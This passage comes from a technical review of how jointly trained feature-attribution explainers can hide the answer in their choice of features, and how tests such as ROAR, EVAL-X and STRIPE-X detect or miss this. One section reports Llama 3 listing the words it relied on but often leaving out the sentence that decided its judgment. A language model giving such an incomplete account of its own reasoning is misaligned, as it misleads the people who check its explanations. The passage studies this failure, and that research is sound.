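A code can also leave most of the real evidence in place and drop a single feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin in the blood signals heart damage, and a heart scan is then the best guide to the patient's risk of dying. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explainer can read the troponin value and, depending on the value, show only the heart scan or only the chest X-ray. The predictor can tell from this choice whether troponin was abnormal, so it doesn't need the value. A doctor who reads the explanation would wrongly conclude that troponin played no part.

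Troponin is a control-flow feature here because it decides which other features determine the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours leaving such features out of the mask when labels follow a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. If the explainer shows only the features at the end of the branch, the predictor can infer the branch from which features it sees. Adding the control-flow feature would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

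They tested this on artificial data with 11 features. The label depends on one of two groups of features, and the sign of feature 11 determines which, so a correct explanation always includes feature 11. According to the lemma, the best joint solution never includes it. The table shows how often each method selected feature 11.

| Features that determine the label | L2X (%) | INVASE (%) |
|---|---|---|
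| 1–2 or 3–6 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 31.2 | 47.2 |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 61.5 | 37.6 |

Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's rates above zero to incomplete training, and L2X's to being allowed more features than it needed. In the last row, L2X could show five features but needed only four, so including feature 11 carried no penalty.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a simpler code that needs only the control-flow feature. In its example, this feature is the temperature: a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and mostly on iced drinks in warm weather. The explainer shows the temperature only on cold days. On warm days the predictor receives a zero in its place and learns that this zero means "warm". The explanations for warm days therefore omit the temperature, although it matters every day. The same trick works if the temperature determines the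 label directly, for instance if a shop sells ice cream only when it is at least 25°C.

With this code, the pair can omit the feature for whichever range of values is most common without losing accuracy. Feature 11 is negative half the time, so the pair can leave it out of at least 50% of explanations. When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment, INVASE included it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. They take these rates as support for their theory because they are close to 50%. I find the match suggestive but not decisive. The visible group of features already reveals the sign of feature 11 in these datasets, so an optimal pair could omit it every time, and the rates that Jethani and colleagues measured on the same kind of data vary widely.

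INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features, and nearly all of its misses came from omitting feature 11. When Ellinson and colleagues counted feature 11 as found every time, that share rose to at least 99.8%.

### A definition of encoding

The corner pixels, the single digit pixel and the missing troponin value are all cases of encoding. Puli and colleagues define it as a dependence that remains after one accounts for the visible values. Let x_S be the values of the features in a set S, and let E_S be 1 if the explainer shows exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explainer encodes if, for some masks that it really produces,

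p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ p(y | x_S).

A surrogate estimates the right side, which is what can be inferred about the label y from the visible values alone. A jointly trained predictor estimates the left side, which also depends on the explainer's choice of which values to show.

An explainer encodes only if the visible values leave open whether it would have chosen this set of features, and the choice adds information about the label beyond those values. An explainer that always shows the same features therefore never encodes, and neither does one that chooses between sets purely at random, because its choice carries no information about the label.

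Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with an input of three bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The explainer reads c and shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. The table covers the case in which a is 1.

| What is known | Probability that y is 1 |
|---|---|
| a is 1 | 0.7 |
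| a is 1, and the explainer shows a | 0.9 |
| a is 1, and the explainer shows b instead | 0.5 |

For half the inputs, y follows a, and a predicts y with an accuracy of 0.9. For the other half, y follows b, which is unknown, so the accuracy is 0.5. Over all inputs, a alone therefore predicts y with an accuracy of 0.7, the average of the two. Over the inputs for which the explainer shows a, the accuracy is 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from c, which never appears in an explanation.

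This means that readers cannot understand the explanations from what they show. In a version without noise, y always equals the relevant bit. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1. If c is 1, the explainer shows a and the label is 0. If c is 0, it shows b and the label is 1. Someone studying these explanations would see the mask and the label change together while a and b stayed the same.

Showing c as well would solve the problem. The visible value of c would then account for the choice between a and b, and the choice would reveal nothing more. Puli and colleagues show that, in general, if an explanation doesn't encode, its visible values contain all the information it carries about the label.

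### The same failure in text

Earlier work on text described this failure as "degeneration". There, the explainer selects a few words, called a rationale, and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the explainer selects a comma for every text of one class and a full stop for every text of the other. The predictor would be very accurate even though the rationale would be worthless as an explanation.

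The punctuation code is an invented example. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) looked for a real code in beer reviews. They trained a method published by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola in 2016 to classify comments on a beer's appearance as positive or negative. The method tended to select colour words. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only the words for dark brown or black.

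Yu and colleagues suspect that the explainer used one group of colour words for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so such words are nearly always available. The accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text, which they take as a sign that the code didn't carry over to new reviews. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment, because colour may be related to how much a reviewer liked the beer, and a poor choice of words would lower the accuracy even without a code.

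They found clearer evidence with their own explainer, which first predicts the label from the full text and then receives that prediction as an additional input when it selects the words. The additional input makes it easier for the explainer to learn a code. The next table shows how well one model classified the reviews from the selected words and another from the remaining words. The rationales averaged about eight words.

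| Words selected | Accuracy from these words (%) | Accuracy from the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| By the 2016 method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| By the explainer that receives the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |

The last explainer's own predictor does as well with the selected words as with the full text. But removing those words from the review does less damage than removing random ones, which is hard to explain if they are the real evidence. The selection carries the label whether or not the 85.8% comes partly from the code, which it may, because the second model trains on texts whose gaps show which words the explainer selected.

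In a dataset of longer reviews that also covered smell and taste, people had marked the relevant passages. When the explainer selected a tenth of the words, giving it the predicted label raised the accuracy from 82.05% to 87.10% but made its explanations worse, with the share of selected words inside the marked passages dropping from 86% to 68%.

A code can also use words that carry real sentiment but describe something other than the movie. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a review calls the writer's day "terrible" and the movie "not great". The explainer uses "not great" to detect that the review is negative, then selects "terrible" because that word alone is stronger evidence of a negative review. The rationale looks convincing, even though "terrible" describes the writer's day.

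Encoding doesn't require joint training. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, a large language model that had not been trained together with a predictor. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the movie. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the movie review and list every word it had relied on. As in the troponin example, the explanations were often incomplete. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, which determines which adjective applies.

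### Interlocking

Joint training can also produce bad masks without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how the two networks can get stuck on a poor selection. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the first is more informative. If the explainer happens to start by showing the second, the predictor learns to read only that one. It would then do badly if the explainer switched to the first sentence, so the explainer has no reason to switch. The paper calls this interlocking and illustrates it with these losses (lower is better):

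| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Explainer shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best result is a loss of 1. But once the networks have reached a loss of 2, neither can improve by changing alone.

Letting the predictor adapt fully at every step doesn't help, because the loss is then a concave function of the explainer's probabilities, with its low points at the ends. Let p be the probability that the explainer shows sentence 1. A predictor that has learned sentence 1 has an average loss of 1·p + 20·(1 − p), and one that has learned sentence 2 has 10·p + 2·(1 − p). Both losses are straight lines in p, and a fully adapted predictor always has the lower of the two. As p goes from 0 to 1, the loss rises from 2 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1. Training that lowers the loss in small steps therefore can't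 get from p = 0 to p = 1.

In interlocking, the predictor uses the content of the visible words, but they are not the best ones, so accuracy suffers, as the loss of 2 instead of 1 shows. In encoding, accuracy can be as high as with the full input, and the code is the best solution to the training problem. Better optimisation should therefore reduce interlocking, but it may make encoding worse. The colour words in the beer reviews could be a case of either, since accuracy fell there as well.

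*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* also names an advantage of showing the predictor only the selected words: the other words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. Encoding breaks this guarantee because the explainer still sees the other words, which can change the prediction by changing the selection.

### When the explainer receives the label

The explainers discussed so far have to work out the answer from the input, but some also receive the class to be explained. If this class is the true label, the mask can contain information that isn't in the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage.

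An explainer that receives the class label can hide it in the mask by leaving out evidence against that class. In one example, a hospital note records that a patient "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the patient did return and the explainer receives this label, it can drop the word "denies". The note then seems to report chest pain, and the chance appears to be 80%.

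An invented example shows how this distorts a score. Suppose patients have two symptoms, one that points to a disease and one that points away from it. The first symptom alone puts the chance of disease at 80%, the second alone puts it at 20%, and both together leave it at 50%. The explainer shows only the first symptom for patients who have the disease and only the second for those who don't. A model given the masked record then assigns the true label a probability of 80% every time, compared with 50% for the full record, so hiding half the evidence appears to make the disease easier to predict.

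Encoding can't have this effect because an encoding explainer computes its mask from the input alone, so the mask can't contain more information about the label than the input does. Label leakage also doesn't require a jointly trained predictor. In the example, the model that receives the record can be a well-trained surrogate that was trained separately from the explainer.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested seven methods that take a class as input, including Grad-CAM and FastSHAP, on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods, when given the true label, picked top-ranked features that scored better than the full input. To check whether the surrogate was just more accurate on small subsets, which would raise the score without any leakage, they ran two methods that don't receive a class and so can't leak the label on average.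 These exceeded the full-input score only slightly, and on only two of the datasets, so most of the other methods' excess probably came from leakage.

Outside of tests, the true label is usually unknown, so people ask for an explanation of the class the model predicts. The explainer then has no information beyond the input, so its masks can't beat the full input on average. But for particular inputs, they can make the predicted class look more certain than it is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a doctor has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. If the highlights include only evidence for death, the doctor misses the evidence for survival, which is nearly as strong and may matter for treatment.

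A mask for one class is still useful for some questions. A chemist who wants to know which parts of molecules stop bacteria from growing can request the mask for the growth-stopping class every time, so the choice of class gives no information about any particular molecule. For a diagnosis, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend also looking at the explanations for all the other classes, though they admit this may be too much to expect of users.

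## How can a hidden answer be detected?

When an explainer encodes the answer in its choice of features, the predictor trained with it learns the code. That predictor's accuracy can therefore be high whether the answer lies in the visible values or in the choice of features. A model that hasn't learned the code can't use it, so detecting the code requires classifying the masked inputs with another model. The result depends heavily on what that model is trained on.

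### Why retraining fails

Training a new model on the explainer's masked inputs is not a reliable test, because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new model can also learn to read the answer from the mask. When L2X shows one pixel per digit, the pixel's position reveals the digit. A new network trained on the same masks would learn the same link, and its high accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the explanations are good.

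The best-known test with retraining is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to compare saliency methods. They replace the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test picture, then train a new classifier from scratch. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

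Without retraining, a network can misclassify altered pictures just because they look unfamiliar. ResNet-50 classifies 76.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures still reached 63.5%. Most of the fall without retraining therefore comes from the pictures' unfamiliar look, and only a small part from missing information.

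The classifier that ROAR retrains can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good mask marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained classifier still gets the answer right, and the good mask gets a bad score. To measure how much masks can reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks for CIFAR-10 pictures without any pixel values. For one saliency method, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that received the full pictures.

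Their remedy, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of its surroundings. This makes the missing pixels much harder for a network to detect, and retraining is no longer necessary. When the holes were filled with a fixed colour and the network was not retrained, the ranking of eight saliency methods with the most important pixels removed first was almost uncorrelated with the ranking when the least important went first (0.01). With ROAD the correlation was 0.58. ROAD is still used as a check that limits leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

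A good ROAR or ROAD score doesn't show that a map contains information about the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed saliency maps with two methods that used neither the picture nor the classifier, so the smoothing couldn't add information about the classifier. Yet the two methods improved ROAR scores in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and ROAD scores in 76 and 78. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a retrained classifier had 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

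### A code that ROAR rewards

Some codes get the best possible ROAR score, and a better filling wouldn't change that. In the three-bit example from the previous section, the label y follows a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, with 90% reliability, and the encoding explainer shows only the relevant bit. If ROAR removes that bit, b and c remain in the first case, and a and c in the second. In both cases the remaining bits carry no information about y, so the new model can only guess.

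Puli and colleagues prove that this ROAR score is optimal. The explainer leaves out c, which matters for every input, but ROAR doesn't penalise the omission because c is useless without the bit it points to.

They report the same failure for FRESH, which they describe as a test that deletes the selected words and predicts the label from the rest. The original paper, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), instead presents FRESH as a way to build a text classifier that comes with explanations. Jain and colleagues train one model on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to pick out the most important words. They then train a separate classifier on those words alone.

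FRESH would fail as a test in this form too. In the three-bit example, the visible bit matches the label 90% of the time, so a classifier trained on the selections would be 90% accurate, which is the best any classifier can do with all three bits.

Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the final classifier sees only the selected words. But the model that guides the selection reads the whole text, and they acknowledge that their approach can't readily explain why it selected a particular passage. They also asked people to classify texts from the selected passages. This is a useful check because people haven't learned any code that the selection might use to convey the answer. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. For questions about a text, the figures were 69% and 65%. The film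 passages evidently contained real evidence, though people could still be misled by a word like "terrible" if it described the writer's day rather than the film.

### A model that can't learn the code

EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, is the test behind the "separate model" that could not read L2X's one-pixel masks. Its network q is a surrogate trained on labels. Since the random subsets in its training have nothing to do with the input, there is no code for q to learn. After training, q classifies the explainer's selections. The score is

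EVAL-X = average of log q(y | x_S),

where S is the set of features that the explainer shows for input x. Scores closer to zero are better. Jethani and colleagues themselves report accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, and treat a large fall from the explainer's own predictor to q as the sign of a code.

Puli and colleagues define two standards for such a test:

- Weak detection means that the explanation with the best possible score doesn't encode.
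- Strong detection means that every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does.

EVAL-X meets the weak standard. If q is exact, an explanation falls short of the best possible score by

average of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ).

This is zero only if the visible values predict the label as well as the whole input does. The explainer's choice depends only on the input, so it can't add anything the whole input doesn't contain. At the best score, the choice therefore carries no information about the label beyond the visible values, so the explanation doesn't encode.

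But the explainer can reach this optimum only if it may show as many features as it needs, and explanations usually have to be short. Suppose it may show just one of the three bits. If it shows the relevant bit, q gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, because q doesn't know why the explainer chose that bit. The label actually matches 90% of the time, so the score is

0.9·log 0.7 + 0.1·log 0.3 = −0.44.

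An explainer that always shows c is harmless but useless. It leaves q at 50% and scores log 0.5 = −0.69. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explainer higher and fails the strong standard. Puli and colleagues prove that no other way of showing a single bit scores higher than this encoding, so optimising EVAL-X under a strict length limit may produce a code.

Accuracy is an even weaker test. Given the relevant bit, q predicts the matching label and is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three bits, so accuracy gives no sign of a hidden answer. In simulations with five bits, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations tied with the best explanation on accuracy and on the area under the ROC curve. EVAL-X can therefore fail even the weak standard when it uses either measure.

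### Charging for the information in the choice

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ.

Here α is a weight, which they set to 20, and φ is the extra information about the label in the explainer's choice. φ is calculated as the average mutual information between y and E_S, the indicator from the definition of encoding, given the visible values x_S. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

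To estimate φ, one trains a classifier to predict the explainer's choice from the visible values, once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice contains information about the label. In the three-bit example, when a is 1, the chance that the explainer would show a is 50% if the label is unknown, 64% if y is 1, and 17% if y is 0. Averaged over the two labels, the information gained is 0.102 nats. The table shows the results for four explainers.

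| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit and c | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant bit only | Yes | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The encoding explainer drops from second place to last. Any weight above about 2.5 would be enough for this.

The score of −0.69 in the last row is also a useful threshold. It is the score for predicting from label frequencies alone when there are two equally common labels. Visible values can't make an exact q score worse than that on average, so an explanation that doesn't encode never scores below it. If the estimates are right, an explanation with a lower STRIPE-X score must encode.

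A score above the threshold is less conclusive. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, there is a weight at which the non-encoding one scores higher. But the weaker the code, the larger that weight has to be. Suppose an explainer always shows a, except on a random 1% of inputs, where it uses the code. With a weight of 20, its STRIPE-X score is about −0.62, better than the −0.69 for always showing c. With a fixed weight, STRIPE-X therefore detects strong codes but can miss weak ones.

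### Dogs, cats and film reviews

Puli and colleagues compared the tests on pictures made of four patches. Each left patch is plain red or blue, and each right patch shows a cat or a dog. The label is the animal at the top right if the top left patch is blue, and the animal at the bottom right if that patch is red. A good explanation shows the top left patch and the animal that determines the label.

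The table gives the scores of five ways to choose patches. The ROAR score is the loss of a classifier retrained on the remaining patches, so higher is better. A score of 0.69 means the classifier learned nothing from those patches.

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding colour and the right animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
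| The top or bottom colour patch, depending on the predicted label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The one patch whose prediction best fits that of the whole picture | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, but ranks the same two encoding explanations above a non-encoding one that always shows the bottom right patch. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below both non-encoding ones.

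The code in the last row falls only narrowly below the threshold of −0.69. Its penalty of 0.46 implies a φ of 0.023, so it would have stayed above the threshold if the weight had been below about 12.

They also applied STRIPE-X to the film reviews for which Llama 3 often left out the sentence that determines which adjective describes the film. They tested the five most common selections of words, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above the threshold, so it did not indicate a problem. But φ was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78.

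For example, Llama 3 lists only "hollow" for a review that calls the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", but only "resplendent" when the adjectives are swapped in the next sentence.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Llama 3 was instructed to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few as possible. The second instruction resembles the length penalty that encourages codes in joint training, and the paper reports no comparison with a prompt without it.

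### Attacks on the tests

Anyone who knows how a test works can try to build explanations that pass it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried this on EVAL-X with film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Jethani and colleagues had not specified how large a fall in accuracy should count as suspicious, so Hsia and colleagues chose 10%.

The first attack predicts the label with an ordinary classifier, which was 92.5% accurate. It then selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label, based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. The selection uses nothing from the classifier except the predicted label. The table shows how accurately an EVAL-X model classified the reviews from the selected words.

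| Words selected | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X catches the attack at one and five words, but from ten words on the fall stays within the tolerance.

I find this attack less damaging than it sounds. The words most typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, so q should use them. The selection is at fault because it omits opposing evidence and doesn't show how the classifier reached its answer. EVAL-X measures how well the visible words predict the label, so an explanation can score well without being faithful to the classifier.

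The second attack is more serious because it targets q itself. An attacker with access to q can search the review for a single word that makes q give the desired label, and the accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. Without access to q, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and selected words by majority vote. The accuracy stayed within the tolerance from 50 words on.

Puli and colleagues' response to the idea of gaming EVAL-X is their theorem on weak detection, which shows that an explanation that truly maximises the score can't encode. The theorem is correct, but it assumes log-probabilities, an exact q and no limit on the number of features. The attacks used accuracy and the area under the ROC curve and limited the number of words, and the second also exploited errors in q. Most practical uses of EVAL-X will violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

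Hsia and colleagues also found a way to game sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the measures that run the classifier itself on the marked words and on the rest. They put a second network in front of the classifier to detect whether an input is the full text, only the marked words or only the rest. Full texts still go to the classifier, so its answers and explanations usually stay the same. For the other two, the system returns whatever confidence gives the best score. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations from attention weights. With the added network, randomly chosen words reached a combined score of 0.77, while the best real method scored 0.37 without it. EVAL-X avoids this particular problem because it uses its own model instead of the classifier.

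### When the estimates are wrong

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X both rely on networks that only approximate the true probabilities. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two of an input's four features determine the label and the other two are noise. Suppose q wrongly assigns probability 1 to label 1 when only the first noise feature is visible, and probability 1 to label 0 when only the second is visible. An explainer that computes the label and shows the matching noise feature then gets a perfect EVAL-X score of zero.

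Less extreme errors are probably common. In the last row of the table, the explainer shows only the relevant animal in the cat and dog pictures. If both colours and both animals are equally common, the extra information φ should be 0.22, but the value calculated from the reported scores is 0.023, about a tenth of that. The networks apparently had trouble telling cats from dogs, since even the best explanation scored −0.34 on EVAL-X instead of the ideal zero. Their errors made the code look much weaker than it was, and it was only just detected, thanks to the large weight.

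Errors can also produce false alarms. The best explanation in that experiment doesn't encode, but its STRIPE-X score was 0.04 lower than its EVAL-X score. A larger weight would detect weaker encoding, but it would also magnify such errors.

Fine-grained masks also make φ hard to estimate. A network has to learn when the explainer chooses a particular set of features, which requires many examples of each set. The experiments had only a handful of possible selections, such as single patches or the five most common lists of words, but an explainer that marks individual pixels may never produce the same mask twice. EVAL-X has the same weakness as the surrogate on very sparse masks.

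Artificial data make these estimates unnecessary because the important features are known in advance. In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues used such data to count how often explainers left out the feature that decides which others matter. This approach needs no second model, but it can only test a method in general, not its explanations of a real X-ray or review. STRIPE-X is the most direct test on real data so far, but its results do not seem to have been independently replicated.

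## How can explainers be kept from hiding the answer?

EVAL-X can detect when an explainer encodes the answer in its masks, because EVAL-X's network never trains on those masks. REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, applies the same principle while training the explainer, so the predictor never learns to decode the answer from the masks. Other methods still train the explainer and predictor together, but disguise the gaps that masking leaves in the input or add an adversary that exploits any encoded answer.

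### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X gives the predictor and the explainer separate objectives. The predictor trains like a surrogate on labels, with a random set R of visible features for each example. Training adjusts its weights φ to

maximise the average of log q(y | x_R; φ).

The explainer draws its own set S, and training adjusts its weights θ to

maximise the average of log q(y | x_S; φ) − λ·(number of features in S).

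The predictor scores the explainer's masks in the second objective, but those masks never change φ, whereas in joint training they do. The two networks can train at the same time, or the predictor can train first. Jethani and colleagues got similar results either way.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor was 93.8% accurate, and a separate model trained on random masks was 86.7% accurate on the same selections. For the joint methods, the separate model was only 11.4% to 56.9% accurate. REAL-X's seven-point drop can't come from a code its predictor has learned. Both networks have the same training objective and differ only in their errors, so the explainer has probably learned to exploit some of its own predictor's errors.

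REAL-X selected feature 11 every time in the three artificial datasets where that feature's sign decides which other features matter. The table compares REAL-X with INVASE on all the important features.

| Features that determine the label | REAL-X: important features found (%) | REAL-X: irrelevant share of selection (%) | INVASE: important features found (%) | INVASE: irrelevant share of selection (%) |
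|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 98.4 | 10.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 93.5 | 2.6 | 86.3 | 1.1 |

REAL-X misses less but also marks more irrelevant features, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to a predictor that has to cope with random selections.

Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. REAL-X's masks followed the edges of the heart. A doctor can evidently use such masks, but the ranking doesn't show whether the masks include everything the explainer relied on.

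### When the explanation has to be very short

REAL-X can still produce explanations that encode. Puli and colleagues ran it on simulated data with five features, where one feature decides which of two others determines the label, and let it show only one. On at least 80% of the inputs, it showed the feature that determined the label and left out the one that decides between the two. When they ran it on the pictures made of two coloured patches and two animals, with a limit of one patch, it showed only the animal that the colour indicated on every picture.

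The predictor in REAL-X can't learn a code, but the explainer can raise its own score without one. In the three-bit example, the explainer can read c and show only the bit that c points to, which hides c even though the choice of bit depends on it. The predictor then gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 it would give if it saw only c.

With a limit of two bits, the explainer could show c as well, and the predictor would give the matching label a probability of 0.9. Puli and colleagues proved that the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding. Their theorem covers this case, but the explainer cannot reach that score with a limit of one bit. A penalty can have the same effect as a fixed limit. The table gives the value of REAL-X's second objective for three penalties per bit, with an ideal predictor.

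| What the explainer shows | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| The relevant bit only (encodes) | −0.49 | −0.59 | −0.74 |
| The relevant bit and c | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.93 |

The complete explanation scores best at a penalty of 0.05, the encoding one at 0.15, and an empty mask at 0.30. The best option changes at penalties of about 0.12 and 0.25. Adding c improves the prediction by only 0.12, so leaving c out is better at any higher penalty.

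The perfect result for feature 11 may not carry over to real images. It came from artificial data, for which Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, 0.05 or 0.1. For digits and X-rays, they instead chose the sparsest setting that kept accuracy acceptable. That rule favours selecting few features, which is when an explainer gains from encoding the answer in its selection. Nobody knows, also, which features the explainer should have included in these images.

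STRIPE-X detected the encoding in both of Puli and colleagues' experiments, so one could loosen the limit until STRIPE-X no longer detects encoding. They also suggest training explainers on STRIPE-X directly, but leave this to future work.

### Filling the gaps with ordinary values

REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, although the explainer will use only a few of them. Ellinson and colleagues wanted to keep joint training, in which the predictor can specialise. Their method, Hide&Seek, makes the gaps hard to recognise. It replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from the same feature in the data:

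z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x̂ is the random replacement and the predictor receives z.

In the café example, the predictor could learn that a zero in place of the temperature means "warm". If the replacement is instead another day's temperature, the predictor can't tell that the value was replaced and will often respond to the wrong weather, so the explainer has to show the real value. Taking replacements from other pictures also defeats the corner-pixel code. A corner pixel is black in nearly every picture of a digit, so its replacement is black too, and the predictor can't tell whether the explainer showed that pixel.

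The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so ordinary backpropagation works. If the filling were zero, a network could recover the faint values that such a mask leaves behind, but here the random replacement obscures them. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the predictor can become accurate before the explainer has to keep the mask small.

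Hide&Seek found the deciding feature in 100% of cases (the median over 20 runs), as did REAL-X, while INVASE found it in about 51%. The next table shows results from Ellinson and colleagues' own runs on the same three kinds of artificial data as the table above.

| Method | Important features found (%) | Irrelevant share of selection (%) | Typical time for training and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
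| Hide&Seek | 97–99 | 3–4 | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 88–98 | 4–15 | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 83–90 | 1–9 | 79 minutes |

One weakness of Hide&Seek is that it draws each feature separately, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a hot day with heavy snow. A predictor could in principle learn to spot them. Ellinson and colleagues tested for this with correlations of up to 0.9 between all features, and the method still found the deciding feature more than 99.4% of the time. It did worse on real credit card records with an artificial label whose rule depended on the customer's age. There it found 87–96% of the important features, but 28–39% of the features it marked were irrelevant. REAL-X found only 48–79% of the important features, and a similar share of those it marked were irrelevant.

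Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an ideal version with strict on-or-off masks and replacements that fit the visible values. That seems too strong. Suppose one feature is a coin flip unrelated to the label, and the explainer has worked out the label from the other features. If the label is 1, the explainer shows the coin when it is heads and hides it when it is tails. If the label is 0, it does the reverse. Each hidden coin is replaced with a new flip, so the predictor receives heads 75% of the time when the label is 1 and 25% of the time when it is 0. The coin now predicts the label with 75% accuracy, even though heads and tails are still equally common over all inputs, as in the original data.

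Nothing in the experiments suggests that training finds such a code, and real evidence usually predicts better than a coin flip. But random replacements only hide which features were removed, so the explainer can still choose features because of the values they happen to have.

### Checking what the mask hides

A code usually leaves the real evidence outside the mask. If an explainer marks a comma to signal a positive review, the words of praise remain in the rest of the text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this in a method called complement control, which adds a second predictor that learns to classify the text from the hidden words alone. The explainer's loss then includes the term

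max(L_shown − L_hidden + h, 0),

where L_shown and L_hidden are the losses of the two predictors and h is a margin. The term disappears only when the hidden words predict the label worse than the shown words by at least h.

The table shows how accurately the two predictors classified beer reviews and the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as cause and effect. A good explainer leads to high accuracy on the shown words and low accuracy on the hidden words.

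| Explainer | Beer: shown (%) | Beer: hidden (%) | Relations: shown (%) | Relations: hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| With complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Receives the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| With complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

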